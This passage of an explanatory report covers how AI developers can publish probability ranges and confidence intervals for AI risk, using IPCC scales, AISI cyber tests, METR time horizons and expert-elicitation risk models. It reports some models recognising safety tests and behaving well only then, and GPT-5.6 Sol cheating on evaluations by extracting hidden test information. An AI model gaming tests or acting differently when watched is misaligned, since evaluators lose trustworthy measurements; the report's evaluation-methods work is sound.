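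Psychologists have since tested this with much larger groups, often using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC publishes a table defining its probability words, so researchers can compare readers' interpretations with the intended meanings. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently interpreted the probabilities as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the numerical range was printed beside the word.

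This result applies to any developer that plans to define "low" in an appendix. Readers misinterpreted the IPCC's terms even though it had published definitions, so the range needs to appear in the same sentence as the word.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in *Communicating environmental risks* (2011) that people gave the same probability word a higher number when it described a more severe outcome. If a developer calls both an engineered epidemic and a software fault "unlikely", and means the same probability for both, readers may therefore think the epidemic is more probable.

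### Scales that define the words

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both assign a range of probabilities to each likelihood term. The US ranges come from the 2015 version of *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, which sets standards for analysts.

| Word | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
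| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest level | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

The two institutions use the same words for different probabilities. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in an American intelligence assessment and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", while each American range starts where the previous one ends. If a developer says "unlikely" without naming a scale, readers have to choose which scale to apply.

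Some of Anthropic's claims would be easier to test if it adopted an existing probability scale. On the IPCC scale, "likely" means at least a 66% chance, so harm that is "likely to be mitigated" could still have about a one in three chance of not being mitigated. Many readers would hesitate to call that low. Anthropic may well have meant something much stronger, which a defined term would have made clear.

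Neither scale would work for catastrophes, though. The lowest level on the IPCC's scale runs from 0 to 1%, so, like "plausibly", it doesn't distinguish a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance. Most levels on both scales describe chances that nobody would accept for a disaster that could kill millions.

Aircraft regulators have a scale better suited to rare disasters. European guidance on certifying large aircraft calls a failure "remote" if its chance per hour of flight is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, "extremely remote" if it is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, and "extremely improbable" if it is lower still. The first two terms each span a factor of a hundred, so the scale separates risks that the IPCC's would group together. Engineers can defend such small numbers because they can test parts, record failures over millions of flights and calculate how likely independent systems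 are to fail together. AI developers could use the same spacing, but they would have much weaker evidence for placing a model on the scale.

A scale for AI would also have to separate probability from harm. Anthropic's "low" refers to expected harm, so a table of probabilities can't define it. A 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people and a 1% chance of one that would kill 100,000 both give 1,000 expected deaths, but a health agency would prepare for them very differently. A developer could avoid this confusion by publishing a range for the probability of harm above a stated size, such as a thousand deaths.

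### The case for using words

Developers have reasonable grounds for avoiding numbers, the best being that they may not have any worth publishing. If Anthropic's staff can't agree on a likelihood for automated R&D, a figure such as 0.3% would wrongly suggest to outsiders that someone had calculated it. Journalists would probably repeat it without the qualifications, and a figure of 0.4% in the next report would look like a measured increase. Describing the risk as "low" avoids giving that impression. Staff may also have good reasons to think a new model is riskier than the last without being able to put a probability on either, and they can express that comparison in words.

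*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) reports that rounding more than 800,000 numerical forecasts about world politics to coarser categories, like those intelligence analysts use, made them less accurate. The detail in the original numbers was therefore informative. But events soon settled those questions, which rarely happens with estimates of catastrophe, so the study doesn't show that a developer's numbers would be equally informative.

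The worry about false precision applies most strongly to single figures. A developer that believes the yearly chance of catastrophe is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 can publish that range. The range expresses as much uncertainty as the word "low", and it also shows that the developer has not ruled out 1 in 100. Some developers may prefer "low" for this reason, because it sounds acceptable in a way that a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe does not.

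## Ranges from test results

Test results are the easiest place for developers to start publishing ranges, because testers run the model and count what happens. Calculating a basic range takes about a minute, but evaluators often leave it out. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time they gave results without estimating how much they might vary.

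### From a pass rate to an interval

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model completes it by carrying out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 runs.

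That is a pass rate of 30%, but ten runs leave plenty of room for luck. The usual method starts with the standard error, which describes how much the pass rate would typically vary if testers repeated the whole test. For a pass rate p in n runs:

- standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)
- 95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard error is 0.145 and the interval runs from 2% to 58%. This formula works badly in small samples. With one success in ten, the lower end of the interval falls below zero. With none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that evaluators should use other methods for small tests.

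The Wilson interval is one such method. It contains every true success rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, where the analyst calculates the standard error from that true rate and not from the observed one. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, the interval is centered at 35.6% and extends 24.8 percentage points to either side, so it runs from about 11% to 60%.

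| Successes in 10 runs | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |

The row for two successes applies to a comparison in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), which reported 2 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI later reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 as well. With so few runs, a single success can create or remove a lead, as the intervals show.

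### When two intervals overlap

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. Its interval, 31% to 83%, overlaps the earlier checkpoint's, 11% to 60%, by nearly 30 percentage points, but the overlap does not show that the newer checkpoint is no better.

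The overlap means only that ten runs of each version are too few to settle the question. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The observed gain is 30 points, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% range from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 60. If the versions were equally good, with nine successes in the twenty runs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

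Two models' intervals can also overlap when the difference between the models is fairly clear. Suppose one model passes 50 of 100 tasks and another passes 65 of a separate 100. Their intervals are 40% to 60% and 55% to 74%, but the interval for the difference is about 1 to 28 points, which excludes zero.

Other results can help when the pass rate is inconclusive. The newer checkpoint also completed a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so this is some evidence of a real improvement. AISI also counts the steps a model completes in each attempt, which is more informative than recording only success or failure. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

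Readers need to check what the shading on such charts means. AISI's chart of average steps, for example, shades the area between the best and worst runs. More runs can only widen that band, whereas they tend to narrow a confidence interval.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

These formulas assume that each result is independent of the others. Ten attempts at The Last Ones nearly meet that assumption for estimating how often a model can take over that network. They provide very little evidence about its success rate on company networks in general, because AISI has tested the model on only two.

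The same problem arises when a test has several questions about one document or several bugs in one program. A model that understands the program will probably find all the bugs. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between results in the same group. If a test has 100 questions in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the test is about as informative as 33 independent questions. At a pass rate of 60%, the 95% interval would extend about 17 points to either side instead of 10. Miller found that on some popular tests the clustered standard error was over three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

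Repeating a task adds less information than it seems to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so for most of those tasks one run gave the same result as six.

The variance of an average over n tasks, with K runs of each, is:

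(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

Suppose a test has 30 tasks divided like METR's, and the model succeeds half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results. With one run per task, the standard error is 9.1 points. Six runs per task reduce it to 7.8, and more runs could never reduce it below 7.5. An analyst who treated the 180 runs as independent would get 3.7, and the published range would be less than half as wide as it should be. A developer with money for more testing should usually spend it on new tasks rather than more runs of the same ones.

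Analysts can handle both problems with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They give each task its own success rate and assume that rates within a family of tasks cluster around a family average, and that family averages vary around an overall average. Fitting the hierarchical model gives a credible interval at each level. If an AI model passes a task in two out of two attempts, its estimated success rate on that task will be below 100%, because the estimate also reflects results on the other tasks in the family. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at AISI set out a version of this approach in *HiBayES*. The drawback is that the results depend on the analyst's prior beliefs and grouping of tasks, especially when there are only a few families.

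Combining several scores into one creates a similar problem. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, studied a score built from measures of accuracy, explainability and robustness on the same test cases. In simulations, 95% intervals that treated the three measures as independent contained the true score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time. When they instead redrew the test cases at random and recalculated all three measures on each new set, the intervals contained the true score between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time.

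### A trial with very few successes

Small numbers make results uncertain in uplift studies too. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together represented a way of producing a virus. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

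Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. An interval for the difference, calculated from those counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. "No significant difference" accurately summarizes that result, but "no uplift" would not.

The group with AI models also did better on four of the five individual tasks for which the trial had results. The researchers pooled these results in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It also covers only models from mid-2025. A developer that cites the trial as evidence of low risk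 should publish the whole interval and say how much more capable its current model is.

### When testers see no failures

Safeguard tests often end with no failures at all, and a developer may be tempted to report a failure rate of zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a result only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

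A model that fails none of 300 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%. (This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval is about 1.3%.) If people made 100,000 similar requests after release, a 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures. About 60 tests with no failures would support a claim that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, the limit in xAI's framework. A claim of fewer than 1 in a million would take about 3 million such tests.

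Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss for the same reason. If an AI agent attacks the wrong network in three runs out of a thousand, testers who watch 300 runs have a 41% chance of never seeing it happen.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble what the model will meet in deployment. Both assumptions often fail. If a developer produces its 300 requests by rewording 30 originals ten times each, the test may be little more informative than one with 30 independent requests, and the bound rises towards 10%. Real attackers keep trying requests until something works and then share it, so the model can fail on a far higher share of their requests than of any sample the developer drew. A developer could report "no failures in 300 tests, which would allow a rate of up to 1% if real requests resembled these", and then describe how real requests differ from the tests.

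### From task results to a time horizon

METR uses test results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length means the time skilled humans need, and the model is usually several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%. METR produces the estimate in four steps.

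1. It estimates how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. It runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as human time rises: chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time for a task, β controls how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.
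4. It calculates an interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR gives "at least 16 hours" instead of an exact best guess because it warns that its tests are unreliable above that length. The interval extends below 16 hours because it describes how much the result could change if METR had chosen different tasks from the same pool. A developer that quotes only "at least 16 hours" makes the lower end sound much firmer than it is.

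The upper end is especially uncertain because there are few hard tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR has to see a model fail to find the point at which it starts failing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and received an interval of 5 to 66 hours, whereas METR's intervals had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). In the same note on the measure's limitations, METR warned against caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

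More long tasks would narrow these ranges. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and got tighter intervals for recent models (METR, 2026). Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Mythos Preview interval comes from the older set.

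The shape of the curve is also a choice, and METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Bootstrapping the original curve cannot reveal this, because every round uses the same shape.

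### What the interval leaves out

Sampling error shrinks as testers add tasks, but several other errors do not. A larger test can even be more misleading, because it can put a narrow interval around the wrong value.

Weak capability elicitation lowers test results. When AISI measures cyber time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that AISI estimated at over eight hours. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI says that its token limit and simple agent software understate what models can do. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Outside evaluators also have limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude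 Opus 5.5 to run capability tests, and used five tasks.

A developer can address this by publishing results for several token budgets and labelling the highest score as a minimum. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, it should not present the upper end of the interval as a limit on the model's ability. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) calls for more precise and repeatable measurement, partly because it would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until such methods exist, the developer has to leave a margin for what its testers failed to find.

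Models that recognise tests create a different problem, mainly for estimates of propensity. Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests, but behaves well in 240 of them because it recognises them as tests. Only the other 60 then provide evidence about ordinary use, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If the model recognises all 300, they provide almost no evidence. Developers rarely know how many tests a model recognised. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them.

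Unrepresentative tasks can move a result in either direction. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than many real targets. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences from real work, including that the tasks involve no other agents and few of them punish mistakes. He concludes that METR's measure tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since progress on well-defined software work is still informative, but the published interval does not account for the differences he lists.

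OpenAI's records give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR estimates from its tests that leading models have a 50% success rate on tasks several times longer. The models and methods differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. OpenAI's figures also depend heavily on the kind of work: agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A test with 80% monitoring tasks and 20% coding tasks of this kind would have a pass rate of about 68%. Reversing the proportions would reduce it to about 36% for the same model.

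METR's original analysis treats the time humans need for each task as known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in these times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error had a much larger effect. If METR's human testers were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 16 hours could become 7 or 37. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so readers can have more confidence in METR's trend than in its value for any single model.

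### When scoring matters more than sampling

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one case it used an intermediate submission to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gave results for three ways of treating such attempts.

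| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the standard method, the upper end of the interval is about 3.5 times the estimate, but changing the scoring rule multiplies the estimate by at least 24. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" would not know that another scoring rule gives a figure far outside that range.

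Each of the three rules can distort the estimate. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the upper end of the range was more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

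The spread from 11.3 to over 270 hours is a sensitivity range, and a developer could publish the result like this:

> We estimate that the time horizon at 50% success is 11.3 hours when we count cheating as failure, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours that covers sampling error only. The estimate ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how we treat cheating. We cannot say how likely the true value is to fall within that range, and our tasks do not give reliable results above 16 hours.

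The developer should choose its main scoring rule before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever rule puts the model on the convenient side of a threshold. It should also avoid averaging the three estimates, because the average would depend on which rules it tried and would not describe the model under any of them. If readers need a single cautious range, the developer can take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end, which here gives a range that starts at 5 hours and has no reliable upper limit. That range is uncomfortable to publish, but it accurately describes what this test established.

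Disagreements over method are common even without cheating. Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, so readers usually have no second score to compare with the first.

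An evaluator can also publish a fitted interval beside a wider range that reflects its overall judgement. METR did this when it studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Since October 2025, benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. The wider range is harder to check because no formula produces it, so METR's reasons for extending each end matter as much as the numbers.

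## Ranges from risk models and expert judgement

Developers have no past catastrophes to count for the gravest AI risks, so they have to estimate those risks with a model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models will have to rely heavily on expert judgement, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactor accidents.

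Analysts usually work in this order:

1. Choose a scenario narrow enough to estimate, such as a ten-person criminal group that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees.
2. Split it into factors: how many groups there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Give each factor a range, using records where they exist and experts where they don't.
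4. Combine the ranges.
5. Report the whole distribution of results, so that readers can see a middle value, a range and the chance of passing any figure they care about.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains why the second step is a compromise. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, and they show where attackers get stuck. But each expert may picture a different attack at each step, so the combined estimate may not describe an attack that any of them has in mind. Small errors also build up. An attack with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds about 35% of the time. If experts estimate each step at 85% instead, the result drops to about 20%.

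### Three factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten

In an invented case, a developer thinks that 10 to 100 criminal groups will use its model, that each group will carry out 2 to 20 successful attacks a year, and that each success will cost the victim $100,000 to $1 million. Each of these is a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

Combining the ranges by multiplying the three low ends and then the three high ends gives $2 million to $2 billion. This thousandfold range is much too wide to call a 90% range, because the calculation assumes that all three factors reach the same extreme together. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three lie above their upper ends is only 1 in 8,000.

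A better calculation needs an assumption about the shape of each range. Analysts often choose a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, because it suits quantities that can't be negative but can be very large. On a logarithmic scale, each of these ranges is one power of ten wide. If the factors are independent, the width of their product's range is the square root of the sum of their squared widths, which is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or 1.73 powers of ten. The product therefore has a range of about 54-fold, from $9 million to $465 million, with a median of $63 million.

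If the factors tend to rise and fall together, the range widens. When the logarithms of each pair of factors have correlation r, the width becomes √(3 + 6r).

| Correlation between factors | 90% range for yearly losses | Upper end divided by lower end | Chance that losses exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $9 million to $465 million | 54 | 1% |
| 0.2 | $6 million to $670 million | 112 | 3% |
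| 0.5 | $4 million to $1.1 billion | 281 | 5% |
| 1 (they move in step) | $2 million to $2 billion | 1,000 | 9% |

The median is $63 million in every row, so a developer that published only the median would hide the effect of correlation. The average rises from about $132 million with independent factors to $275 million at a correlation of 0.5, because the largest losses pull it up.

Some correlation is likely in practice, since more profitable crime attracts more criminals. Murray and colleagues expect more groups to attack when attacks are more likely to succeed, but their models do not measure this link. A developer that treats its factors as independent should say so beside the range.

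### Simulation and networks

Real models have more factors, and their distributions have less convenient shapes, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, calculates the result and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. It then sorts the results, and the 5,000th and 95,000th mark the ends of a 90% range. Some companies already use such simulations to estimate their own cyber losses in dollars, following a method called FAIR that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes. The paper also warns that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, which soon makes a model built on past attacks obsolete.

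A Bayesian network adds a map of which factors depend on which. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each factor's probabilities depend on the factors that point to it. If an attacker has to break in and then encrypt the files, the network multiplies the two probabilities, with the second conditional on the first. Suppose instead that the attacker can try both phishing and a software flaw, which have independent 30% and 40% chances of letting the attacker in. The chance of getting in is then 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 58%. If one cause affects several steps, as an attacker's skill does, the analyst can draw it as a shared parent of those steps to include the correlation that simple multiplication leaves out.

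### SaferAI's ransomware model

The nine scenarios in SaferAI's cybersecurity study range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Its three levels of AI capability are no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and AI that could solve the hardest tasks the researchers took from two cybersecurity benchmarks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* sets out one model in full, for ransomware attacks on small companies.

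Even its simplest input, a best guess of 10 criminal groups, involves a lot of judgement. The researchers started from 700 gangs and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those targeted companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attacks a year per group, and the researchers settled on 200.

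Each cell below gives the 5th percentile, the best guess or most likely value, and the 95th percentile, where the paper reports all three.

| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 / 10 / 40 | 4 / 12 / 58 | 5 / 18 / 64 |
| Attacks per group per year | 75 / 200 / 500 | 71 / 215 / 588 | 72 / 250 / 712 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% / 1.6% / 15% | 1.3% / 4.4% / 18% |
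| Recovery cost per success | $0.3m / $0.65m / $1.5m | $0.28m / $0.70m / $1.8m | $0.38m / $0.76m / $1.5m |
| Total yearly losses, with ransoms | $102m | $9m / $103m / $1.75bn | $30m / $196m / $2.9bn |

The $102 million and $103 million in the bottom row are calculated differently, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the AI of 2025 added almost no risk. The first figure is the product of best guesses, and the second is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the most likely values of several quantities doesn't give the most likely value of their product. SaferAI compares averages instead, and on that basis the AI of 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

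The table's middle column can be used to check the square-root rule. The four factors there have ranges of about 16-fold, 8-fold, 34-fold and 7-fold. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give yearly recovery costs a range of about 29,000-fold. The square-root rule gives about 200-fold, which is close to the simulation's 225-fold ($6.2 million to $1.38 billion), even though the distributions are not exactly log-normal.

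Whether uncertainty grows as AI improves depends on how one measures it. From the middle column to the last, the range for total losses widens in dollars, but the ratio of its upper end to its lower end falls from about 200 to 96. A developer that reports growing uncertainty should say which measure it is using.

These ranges describe uncertainty about average yearly losses, and the losses in any one year can fall far outside them. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a single $10 billion attack at between 0.2% and 2%. Expected losses would then be $20 million to $200 million a year, but the actual loss would be either nothing or $10 billion, both outside that range. SaferAI acknowledges that its method handles extreme events poorly and suggests modelling them separately. SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't respond, and both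 assumptions raise the estimates. It advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Experts played by a language model

The two AI columns in the table rest on estimates from five fictional specialists, each played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. SaferAI used them because a human study of one scenario takes weeks or months. It also put the ransomware questions to nine human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. A developer that replaced its human experts with simulated ones could therefore publish a much lower range without any new evidence that its model was safer.

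Oddly, the AI of 2025 also seemed to reduce the risk in two of the simulated experts' scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned partly that AI tools can mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those they had received for the world without AI, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average. An overconfident range can make the average risk look smaller even if the best guess has not changed.

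### How to ask experts for a range

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted took part in a version of the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer on their own, learn what the others said and why, and then answer again. SaferAI's version, called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), adds a group discussion between the two rounds. For every quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting experts choose this probability seems to make them less overconfident than asking them for a range with a fixed probability, such as 90%.

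The procedure can't make every expert consistent. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' has a reason to give a wider range, and SaferAI measured the correlation between that distance and the width of the range. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly adjusted them. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of their figure for a world without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

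The analyst then has to combine the experts' estimates. If one expert puts a probability at 1% to 2% and another at 10% to 20%, averaging the ends gives 5.5% to 11%, a range neither believes. Murray and colleagues instead pick one expert at random for each round of the simulation and draw every factor from that expert's ranges, so the final distribution keeps both views. This method also keeps some correlation between factors, because a pessimist's estimates tend to be high for several at once.

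This method gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts whose ranges prove reliable in a test. Alongside the real questions, the experts give ranges for perhaps ten test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. Cooke's score rewards calibration, meaning that the true answers fall inside the ranges as often as the expert claimed, and then favours narrower ranges among the well-calibrated experts. The analyst can give the worst performers no weight. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true answer on five of ten questions, for example, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tries.

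Good test questions are hard to find for AI risk. Someone who can accurately estimate last year's ransom payments may have no special insight into what criminals would do with an unreleased model. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions probably helps most with factors that resemble past events, such as recovery costs, and least with the effect of new AI abilities.

### The biological-risk study

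For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, often called superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI models had reached certain abilities, or that certain protections were in place.

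The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the higher risk lasted for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the lower rate. With mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the median fell back to 0.4%. Most participants had not expected AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests run alongside the study suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in 2025.

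A median is a point estimate, so a developer that cites this study should also give the spread of answers. It should not say that the AI abilities "cause" a fivefold increase. An expert who imagines a world with such capable AI may also imagine better laboratory equipment or more people with biological training, and the 1.5% would include the effects of those changes.

FRI later had a rare chance to check some of its forecasters, because it had collected their predictions for the trial of mid-2025 models in which AI did not significantly improve novices' overall success in the laboratory. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to include skilled forecasters on a panel, though predicting the result of one trial is much easier than predicting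 an epidemic.

After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would only double. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that risk rises in proportion to uplift. The range of forecasts also narrowed notably, but the participants had seen one another's answers along with the results. Some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about epidemics, so the narrower range may overstate how much the trial taught them.

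### Writing the disaster first

The FRI study could cover epidemics because they are a familiar kind of disaster. *Dark Speculation* addresses disasters that no one has thought to ask about. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that no one has imagined yet. An estimate based only on history leaves out the last two kinds.

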